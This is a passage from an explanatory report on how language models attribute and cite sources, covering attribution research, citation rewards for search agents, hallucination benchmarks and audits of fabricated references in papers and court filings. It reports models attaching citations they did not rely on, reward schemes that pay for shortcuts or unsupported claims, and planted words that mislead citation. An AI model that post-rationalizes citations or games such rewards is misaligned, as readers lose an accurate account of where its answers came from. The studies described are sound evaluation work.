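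The test covered six open models, each with 12 to 70 billion weights or a larger mixture-of-experts design. When asked immediately, all six correctly identified their own words every time, unsurprisingly, since the word was still in their context. They sometimes made mistakes on the user's words, often because they had misreported the word in the first place.

The results changed when the models went through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about them:

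| | User's words attributed correctly | Own words attributed correctly | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Told after each reply whether it was right | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models credited the user with about six in ten of the words that the models had made up. Feedback removed this bias, but their average accuracy stayed only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The models' confidence also did not indicate which of their judgements were right.

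In a long conversation, a model with this weakness could make up a figure and later treat it as something the user had provided. The experiment used isolated words, which are easier to confuse than meaningful claims, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. It also tested memory of a conversation, not of training text. But it suggests that even a record of who said what isn't enough unless the model has learned to use it.

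### Tracing an answer from outside

If a model can't name its source, another program can search the training text for one. Huang and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a training corpus of trillions of tokens for documents containing word-for-word matches to passages in a model's output. This works for quotations, but tracing a paraphrase requires a program that can judge whether a document supports an answer in different words.

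In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier tested programs of this kind on FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 made-up Wikipedia-style articles. Because the articles were fabricated, the researchers knew which one each answer came from. They also added decoys that covered the same topic but left out the fact needed for the answer, so a program that only looked for similar topics would often choose a decoy.

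The best existing search method placed the right article among its top ten for 35.0% of answers, on average across nine open models. A program trained for the task, with decoys among its training examples, raised this to 52.2%. Its top ten still omitted the source for nearly half the answers, even though the collection held only a few thousand articles. The method also needs the candidate documents, so outsiders can't use it to search the undisclosed training data of a commercial model.

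A document that supports an answer may not be what caused the model to give it. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that the training examples with the most influence on an answer need not contain the fact in question. A supporting document is enough to check a claim, but finding out whether a newspaper's archive shaped the answer requires evidence of cause.

### When no single source is responsible

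There may often be no evidence of which documents caused an output. One way to find out whether a document did is to retrain the model without it and see whether the output changes, but this is far too expensive to do for every document. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) introduced a way to avoid the retraining, and Dai and Gifford published results from the method in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They tested diffusion models, which generate images, not language models.

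Their system has several components, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the data. For example, component A might learn from images 1 and 2, component B from images 2 and 3, and component C from images 1 and 3. Switching off A and C leaves only B, which was not trained on image 1. The researchers can then rerun the same prompt from the same random starting point and measure how much the picture changes.

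Diario TI's *Los modelos de difusión pierden trazabilidad individual al ampliar sus datos* reports that the experiments covered 24 such systems, with training sets from 256 to 162,770 images. The researchers removed single images, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. In every setting, these removals changed the output less as the training set grew, an effect the researchers call "attribution decay". They also found it in smaller models that they retrained from scratch, so it isn't just a product of the unusual design.

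MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains that if removing a piece of training data leaves the output the same, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that piece. If this holds for every piece in turn, there is no single source to name, though the output still depends on the training data as a whole. Matching outputs to sources by resemblance doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated share of false matches grew with the size of the collection.

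Semafor's headline *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) overstates the finding. In the study's title, Dai and Gifford describe the outputs of diffusion models as "often" unattributable, and they accept that even a model trained on a very large collection can memorise and reproduce particular images.

The same is probably true of text, although their experiments don't test it. Thousands of documents give the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize, and deleting any one of them would hardly affect a model's answer. No single document is the source of that answer, but nearly any of them could be cited for it. If only one document gives the opening date of a village bridge, deleting it would probably remove the model's knowledge of the date. Attribution decay should therefore matter least for obscure facts, which users most need to check.

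This is also a reason to be cautious about the training recipes. Khalifa and colleagues made sure that each fact had one source, and much of *Cite Pretrain*'s scoring accepts only one document per question. Many documents support a well-known fact, so a model would have to choose among them, and a useful citation would name the most trustworthy one.

### From naming a source to judging it

To choose the most trustworthy document, a model must learn something about sources as well as facts. One approach is to put a short label, such as a web address, in front of each document in pretraining. If pages from an encyclopedia and a joke site differ in style and accuracy, the label helps the model predict the words that follow, so training encourages it to learn what each kind of site is like. Huang and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues used source hints like these in 2025 to steer a model's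 behaviour, but the hints did not teach the model to cite.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn to give more weight to reliable sources. They marked statements in the training text with arbitrary tags. Statements with one tag agreed with the answers to later training questions, while statements with another did not. When the model trained on new statements, it made more use of those with the reliable tag, although no one had told it what the tags meant.

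This is the most direct evidence that next-word training can teach a model which sources to trust. But the tags were much simpler than real sources. A newspaper may be reliable on election results and unreliable on medicine, and a preprint may be the best source on a topic until someone finds an error in it. A model could also give more weight to a good source during training and still be unable to name it when asked.

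Of the three parts of authentication, existence is the easiest, because a list of permitted titles guarantees it. Support is harder, and small models trained for it get about a third of their citations right. The original argument remains strongest on credibility. *Cite Pretrain* counts a citation as correct if the document supports the claim or is the one the question came from, even if the document is false, so a model could get a perfect score while repeating a conspiracy theory and citing the website it came from.

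## Citing and judging sources found at answer time

A model that can search the web doesn't have to remember where it learned a fact. It sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the results, and writes an answer with a citation after each claim. This solves one part of source authentication, since the model can copy the title and address of a page it has just found. It still has to judge whether the page supports the claim and whether the page is reliable.

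### What the training rewards

In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to search the web and collect quotations for its answers. People compared pairs of answers, using the quotations to check the facts, and training favoured the answers they preferred. DeepMind's 2022 model GopherCite backed its answers with word-for-word quotations and could decline a question when its best answer looked weak.

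Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many newer search agents learn from questions with short, known answers. A program checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) warns that this also rewards shortcuts and hallucinated steps that happen to end in the right answer. The paper adds a bonus for good evidence. A language model checks each attempt against a list of requirements, and the bonus grows with the share the attempt meets. Only attempts with the right final answer can earn the bonus.

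Other rewards score the citations one by one. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a program splits the answer into claims and looks up the passages each claim cites. A language model then gives the claim 1 point if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. It also gives 1 point if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't, and decides whether each uncited claim needed a citation. A separate format score measures the share of citation markers that point to a real stored passage.

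*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines similar scores as

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,F_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the score for structure and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of support and relevance, averaged over the answer. If every passage is relevant but only half supports its claim, $F_1$ is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and a well-structured answer earns 0.80. If no passage supports anything, the same structure still earns 0.40.

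*DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge to count a statement as fully supported if most of its information comes from the passage. A sentence with an invented dose could therefore count as fully supported if it correctly named the drug, its maker and its year of approval.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses citations that scientists have already made, so it doesn't need a judge. A model with 4 billion weights receives a passage from a published paper and has up to five actions to search, read, and choose the work that the passage cites. The researchers remove the paper itself from the search results so that the model can't look up the answer in its bibliography. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a model that picks a paper by its title gets the same reward as one that reads it. The researchers treat the scientist's choice as a proxy for the right source, but several papers may support the same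 sentence, and scientists sometimes cite the wrong one.

### Citations that the model did not use

Even a citation that passes every check may not show where an answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. A model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then attach whichever passage fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

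Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether rewards for right answers change this. They gave a model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

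They repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B and three search agents that other researchers had built by training that model with rewards for correct answers. The table shows the share of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage. The first three question sets draw on Wikipedia, and the last draws on other web pages.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
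| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan found that the agents were no more faithful than the model they came from. Their experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely. They tested only small models, and switched off the agents' own searches to keep the evidence equal.

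They also checked how often a model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words. In one version of the test, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rates don't show that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues' test had no such check, so their 57% may not be comparable with the figures in the table.

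The planted words make the cartoon passage look like a source, so this test measures how easily matching words can mislead a model, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Someone who only wants to verify a fact needs a correct citation, whether or not the model used that source to produce its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the facts change, because a model may cite this week's news for an answer that came from two-year-old training data.

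### How often cited claims fail a check

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how well leading models cite sources in longer conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a man accused of assault said the night before that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. The prompts ask for a citation next to each factual claim.

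The checking works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. A search program looks for the cited work, in up to five rounds, and downloads full texts, including PDFs.
3. The program selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A language model decides whether the work exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. Full texts matter because a search result shows only a few lines of a page. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the paper that introduced it, but that paper required answers that should not change over time.

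Programming replies rarely have citations, so the checker reads the whole reply and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and sampled up to five claims per reply. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims about research papers by hand. The automatic checker agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. The checker is therefore good but imperfect, so small differences between models mean little.

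The table gives the hallucination rate as a share of all claims checked, or of all replies for programming.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
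| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |

Search halved Claude's average rate of failed claims, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 on law, and Claude did slightly worse on programming with it. A true claim also fails if the cited work supports only part of it, so these figures don't mean that 30% of what Claude wrote was false. Fan and colleagues also chose subjects where obscure details matter.

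The newest models tested came out in December 2025, so the rates don't describe the models of late 2026, some of which guess far less on AA-Omniscience.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. A reference fails if the work doesn't exist or if any citation detail, such as the year, is wrong. The content figures include almost every claim with a failed reference. The last column shows the total minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims whose citation was accurate but whose source didn't support them.

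| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Either failed | Only content failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| With search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| With search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both GPT-5.2 and Claude. But some claims still cited a work accurately when that work didn't support them. With search, the share of these claims halved for Claude but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, at about 46%. A reader who checks only that the cited paper exists would miss all of these errors.

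Fan and colleagues suggest that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model can get a title and a summary from a search result and still have to guess at the details. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

Errors can also persist through a conversation. Between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply to a research question reappeared in later replies. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the three cited subjects but fell in programming, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

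### Invented subjects and obscure ones

A model that knows it lacks a fact could say so or look it up. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about invented or obscure things. For example, they asked for the elevation of Mount Everbriar, which doesn't exist, and the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, an artist shown in a local gallery. For art and research papers, they used the same question templates for real and invented items, so only the subject differed.

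The models declined questions about invented works more often than questions about obscure real ones, for which they tended to make up answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title does not appear in the training data, while an obscure real one appears enough to prompt a guess. Their explanation fits the familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is still a hypothesis because they looked only at the answers.

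A developer who tests abstention with invented people and places will therefore overestimate how well the model abstains. Models also abstained much more on these short questions than in the long conversations, so a model that answers "I don't know" when asked who wrote a paper may still cite that paper in an essay.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Search engines also return jokes, fiction and propaganda. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, the feature advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because the model had treated Reddit jokes and satirical articles as factual.

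Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, made up US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know anything about them from training. They had GPT-4o write about each one in the styles of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy tracts. Each document came with a matching web address, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The researchers set three tasks:

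- **One bad source.** The only document with the answer is unreliable, so the model should say "I don't know".
- **A contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **A summary.** The two documents contain different facts, and the model should leave out those that appear only in the unreliable one.

These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from *Britannica*:

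| Model | One bad source | A contradiction | A summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When OpenAI's o3 had both an encyclopedia and fan fiction, it almost always preferred the encyclopedia. But when it had only the fan fiction, it almost always repeated it as fact instead of treating it as too poor a source to use.

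The same failure occurred when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a summary. Early in its reasoning, it labelled a fan-fiction document "not a factual source" that should be used with caution. Its draft then mentioned grant programmes that appeared only in that document, and the final version named one of them.

The models also made errors on real articles. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites on the same events and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%. Gemini's was 24.0%, mostly from "I don't know" answers. When prompted to explain, Gemini rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still did not choose between the two.

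Larger models in the same family weren't consistently better, but models that reason before answering usually were. Ahdritz and Kleiman partly blame pretraining, which omits sources and seldom presents two accounts of the same event together. They suggest attaching web addresses to the pretraining text.

The tests involve at most two relevant documents, the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some models suspected that the agencies were fictional. Still, the first task shows a flaw in the citation rewards. A judge that compares a sentence only with the passage it cites would give the full reward to a sentence copied from fan fiction, as long as the citation named the right story.

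### Statistics that can't be right

A respectable analyst's document can still contain impossible numbers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) built office message threads in which four sources disagree about a figure, such as the share of customers a company retains. In the main comparison, three sources roughly agree and the fourth, an analyst, dissents. The analyst describes a sound method and reports either plausible or impossible statistics. The model must give a single estimate.

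In one thread, the analyst puts retention at 75%, based on 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a sample of that size, the margin should be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points either way. The reported margin is 0.03 points, nearly 60 times too narrow, and would require a sample of about 8 million.

When Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review this claim by itself, each identified the interval as a flaw in at least 95% of attempts. In the other two scenarios, they caught an implausibly high correlation in public-health data in 20% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model, and an impossible p-value in a marketing study in at most 23%. The review prompt led the models to criticise every valid claim too, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

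To measure the analyst's influence in a thread, the researchers used

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the others. If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, an estimate of 60% gives (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67. A score of 0 means that the model ignored the analyst and 1 that it followed the analyst completely.

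The table gives average scores. For the last two columns, the prompt included a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. The figures in those columns are the original scores plus the published changes.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
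| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics carried nearly as much weight as valid ones. Part of that weight is reasonable, because the analyst described a sound method in both cases. But the analyst was more persuasive with impossible numbers than with the same method and no numbers. Averaged over the models, impossible numbers added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

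Models sometimes noticed the problem in their reasoning but still relied on the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an interval "suspicious" and then decided to give the analyst significant weight. In the retention threads, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it endorsed the analyst anyway.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism rather than discernment. This fairly describes the effect of a general instruction to verify that each source's statistics are consistent, which lowered trust in valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts in every model except Opus 4.5. But the conclusion seems too strong for the checklist of specific errors, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. The checklist is still impractical, since users would need to know in advance which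 errors to list.

The researchers also trained probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo. When the models read a claim by itself, a probe trained on one scenario could usually tell valid numbers from impossible ones in another. It did little better than chance in the four-source threads. A probe trained to detect whether the analyst's method suited the task worked well even in the threads.

Pradhan and Goley's explanation is that next-word prediction gives a model little reason to check published statistics, because they are almost always consistent. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't help, because it teaches a model to reason from the given numbers without questioning them. They suggest training on material with some false premises that the model has to identify. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for their threads, although training on Song, Shi and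 Zhao's unanswerable maths problems did restore much of a model's lost tendency to abstain.

### Deciding when to search and when to stop

Search reduces how much a model needs to remember. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on Google's factual benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly from memory and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6%. With search, on a different set of questions, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, a gap of 11 points rather than 46.

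But a model with a search tool still has to decide whether to use it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$, and a search costs $k$ points in time and money. If the model has probability $p$ of being right from memory and $s$ after searching, searching pays when

$$(1+L)(s-p) > k$$

With an error penalty of 3 and a search penalty of 0.2, a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. A model should look up a birthday if its confidence is 60% and its estimated confidence after a search is 95%, but not if its confidence is already 98%. The rule fails if the model has 98% confidence in a date it has made up, which is most likely to happen with the obscure subjects in Fan and colleagues' test.

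A developer can avoid having the model decide when to search by making it search every time, but this makes answers slower and more expensive. The model must still judge whether the results are good enough, which requires estimating its chance of being right after the search. Khan and Bhuyan prompted all four of their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages fell short. The models had the same origin and read the same passages, yet their abstention rates ranged from 15% to 52%.

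A model that retrieves sources still needs to know its limits. Training it to recognize them would have to include searches that return nothing useful, or only unreliable sources such as fan fiction, and reward the model for saying so. A reward based only on whether each cited passage supports its sentence doesn't train the model to reject a bad source.

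## Fabricated references in model tests, research papers and court filings

In November 2026, two Stanford University researchers reported that the newest language models rarely invent academic references. That month, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University reported that the share of physical-science, engineering and computing papers with suspect references had more than tripled since 2023. Both findings can be right, because the papers in Topaz's audit appeared before the newest models did, and far more scientists probably take references from chatbots now than in 2023. Scientists may also give chatbots harder tasks than those in the tests, such as finding a source for one particular claim.

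### Repeating a test from 2023

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models. They report in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

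This was one of 50 widely cited findings that they retested on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. The invention of references is one of 22 expired findings. If the effect here is the share of references that are fake, the finding could count as expired with up to 11% of references still fake, a fifth of the original 55%. The results for the two named models are therefore stronger evidence than the label.

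Queen and Zou published the work as a web page. It had not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises *Nature*'s report on the work.

A prompt for a literature review also lets the model choose which works to cite, so it can keep to famous ones. Fabricated references had been a well-known problem for three years, so developers had time to train models against it. Two related findings, about hallucination in niche subjects and invented software package names, still held, but less strongly.

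Earlier models did much worse. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest had errors, often a wrong DOI (a work's permanent identifier).

Some models did even worse in results from early 2026. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built CiteVerifier, a program that checks whether cited works exist, and used it on 375,440 references that 13 models generated for 40 fields of computer science. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, an article written with the help of Claude and ChatGPT, puts the share of invented references at 14% for DeepSeek, 22% for Claude 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Hunyuan. Nearly 99% of references dated 2025 were fake. A model's training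 data contains little or nothing about such recent work, so the model has to guess, as it does with the birthdays of obscure people. Researchers writing a new paper often need these recent references.

### The Lancet audit

Before the audit of physical-science papers, Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive. The papers were published between January 2023 and February 2026. The team judged a reference fabricated if none of four large databases (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) listed its title. *The Lancet* published the results, which The Decoder reported in *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

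An audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate was about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023. It began to climb quickly in mid-2024, reaching 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

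Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist, but all 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical subject. Naddaf and Quill examine an *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* reference that a chatbot invented for a 2025 study. The three listed authors are real and have published together, the volume number is plausible for the year, and the DOI starts like the journal's real ones.

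### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their papers came from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They looked only for titles that don't exist, in four steps:

1. A program searches for each title in an index built from two large databases. This matched 95.1% of references.
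2. GPT-4o-mini removes entries that aren't academic works, which left 2.33% of references unmatched.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. This left 1.54%.
4. It looks up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepts a title if there is a clear record of the work or if several papers cite it.

Some real works still fail all four steps because no database lists them or the program misread the title. The share of unmatched references had been roughly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as ordinary error and attributed only the rise above it to hallucination. If 1% of references had always been untraceable and the figure is now 1.3%, they would attribute 0.3% of references to hallucination, without identifying which ones were fake.

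These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Hallucinated, as a share of references | Number that month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central figure is an estimate for the whole archive based on a 10% sample of its papers. The data ended in August, so the researchers assumed the trends continued to December and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

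### Why the totals are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fake references in PubMed Central in a single month as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Zhao and colleagues' rate per reference is also about 20 times as high, at 0.27%. Topaz's team found 51.3 fakes per 10,000 papers and checked about 39 references per paper, which works out to roughly 0.013% of references.

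One reason is that Topaz's team accused individual papers and so had to leave out doubtful cases, while Zhao and colleagues needed only the total to be right. But their total also includes any references that have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons, such as a growing backlog in the databases. They call their estimate conservative because their method ignores invented details attached to a real title. Their case is also stronger because the same rise appears in four collections with different formats and is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI help.

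The two teams may also have checked different references. Zhao and colleagues extracted 51 references per paper from PubMed Central, compared with 39 for Topaz's team, which probably skipped some. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI in its later audit. If the team did the same for *The Lancet*, it would have missed every invented reference without a DOI.

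That later audit covered 500,000 papers and 21.6 million references. The team's program flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. Suspect references appeared in 6.3 of every 10,000 papers in 2023 and in 23 of every 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

Two other counts help show which total is more plausible. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 56,381 papers from leading computing conferences, and 16 people then spent about a month checking the suspicious references. The table puts all five counts on the same scale. All the rates except Zhao and colleagues' are calculated from the published totals.

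| Count | Papers | How the researchers identified bad references | Papers affected, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topaz's team, *The Lancet* | 2.47 million, 2023 to February 2026 | Title in none of four databases | 11 |
| Topaz's team, later audit | 500,000, 2023 to March 2026 | Title doesn't match database records | 12 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, 2020 to 2025 | Program, then people | 86 |
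| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000, 2025 | Program, then people for the top 100 | About 160 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million, 2020 to August 2025 | Rise in unmatched titles | A rise of 200 to 2,300, depending on the collection |

The periods differ, and Topaz's averages include 2023, when fakes were rare. But *Nature*'s rate for 2025 is more than three times the Lancet audit's rate at the end of that year, and a few hundred publications that looked less suspicious were not checked by hand. This suggests that the Lancet audit misses most invented references and that Zhao and colleagues' estimate is closer to the true scale.

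Some untraceable references did not come from chatbots. According to ZDNet Korea's account of Xu and colleagues' results, between 0.76% and 0.98% of conference papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. *Nature*'s 65 publications probably include some ordinary human errors, whereas Zhao and colleagues subtract such errors from their own figures. Topaz's team does not rule out other causes of the rise it found, such as more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of papers.

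The audits also differ on how fabricated references are distributed across papers and fields. Zhao and colleagues estimate that they are spread thinly over many papers, with only a small rise in papers where at least half the references are untraceable. In Topaz's later audit, 27 papers accounted for over a third of the suspect references. His team found physics worse than computing, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in the social sciences and computer science.

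### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI invented, typically a citation to a case that does not exist. It held 2,022 cases on 5 September 2026. Charlotin says growth has levelled off, presumably meaning that new cases still arrive but no longer at an increasing rate.

Lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, since a fake one can discredit the whole argument. A fake citation in a court filing is therefore more likely to be discovered than one in a research paper. But the database includes only fakes that become public, usually because a judge mentions them, so it omits those that nobody notices or that a lawyer quietly withdraws. It also doesn't record how many filings involved AI, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

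The levelling off could mean that newer models invent fewer cases, that lawyers have become more careful, or that judges no longer write about every fake. Large firms still make the mistake. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, had attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

### Why published fakes can rise while models improve

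Publication delay explains part of the conflict with the Stanford retest. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors submitted most of the early 2026 papers between June and November 2025. None of the audits includes a paper published after March 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out later, so the audits can't show how often authors who use those models publish fabricated references.

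Publication delay is a poor explanation for why fake references became common only in mid-2024, although Topaz's team suggests it. A delay of 200 days after ChatGPT's release would put the start of the rise in June 2023. Preprints on arXiv don't wait for journal review, yet Zhao and colleagues found that fake references in them also began their steepest rise around mid-2024. They suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply references automatically.

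Early search features did not stop models from inventing references. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) found that at least a third of the references GPT-4o gave when tested with web search were not real. These features may therefore have encouraged people to ask for references before the models could supply them reliably.

Wider use can raise the number of published fakes even as models improve. The number depends on three quantities:

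$$F = N \times h \times m$$

The number of fake references that get published is $Nhm$, where $N$ is the number of references that authors take from AI, $h$ is the share of those that the AI invented, and $m$ is the share of the invented ones that authors, reviewers and editors miss. Suppose authors take 10,000 references from chatbots in one year, half of them are fake, and a fifth of the fakes are missed. Then 1,000 fakes are published. If authors later take 200,000 references from a model that invents only a tenth, and a fifth of the fakes are still missed, 4,000 are published, four times as many as before even though the model invents references at a fifth of the earlier rate.

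The retest measures $h$ for one set of prompts, while the audits estimate $F$. There is some evidence that $N$ has grown. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested more use of AI (a correlation of 0.44). They did not measure how many references came from chatbots, so the size of the effect is unknown.

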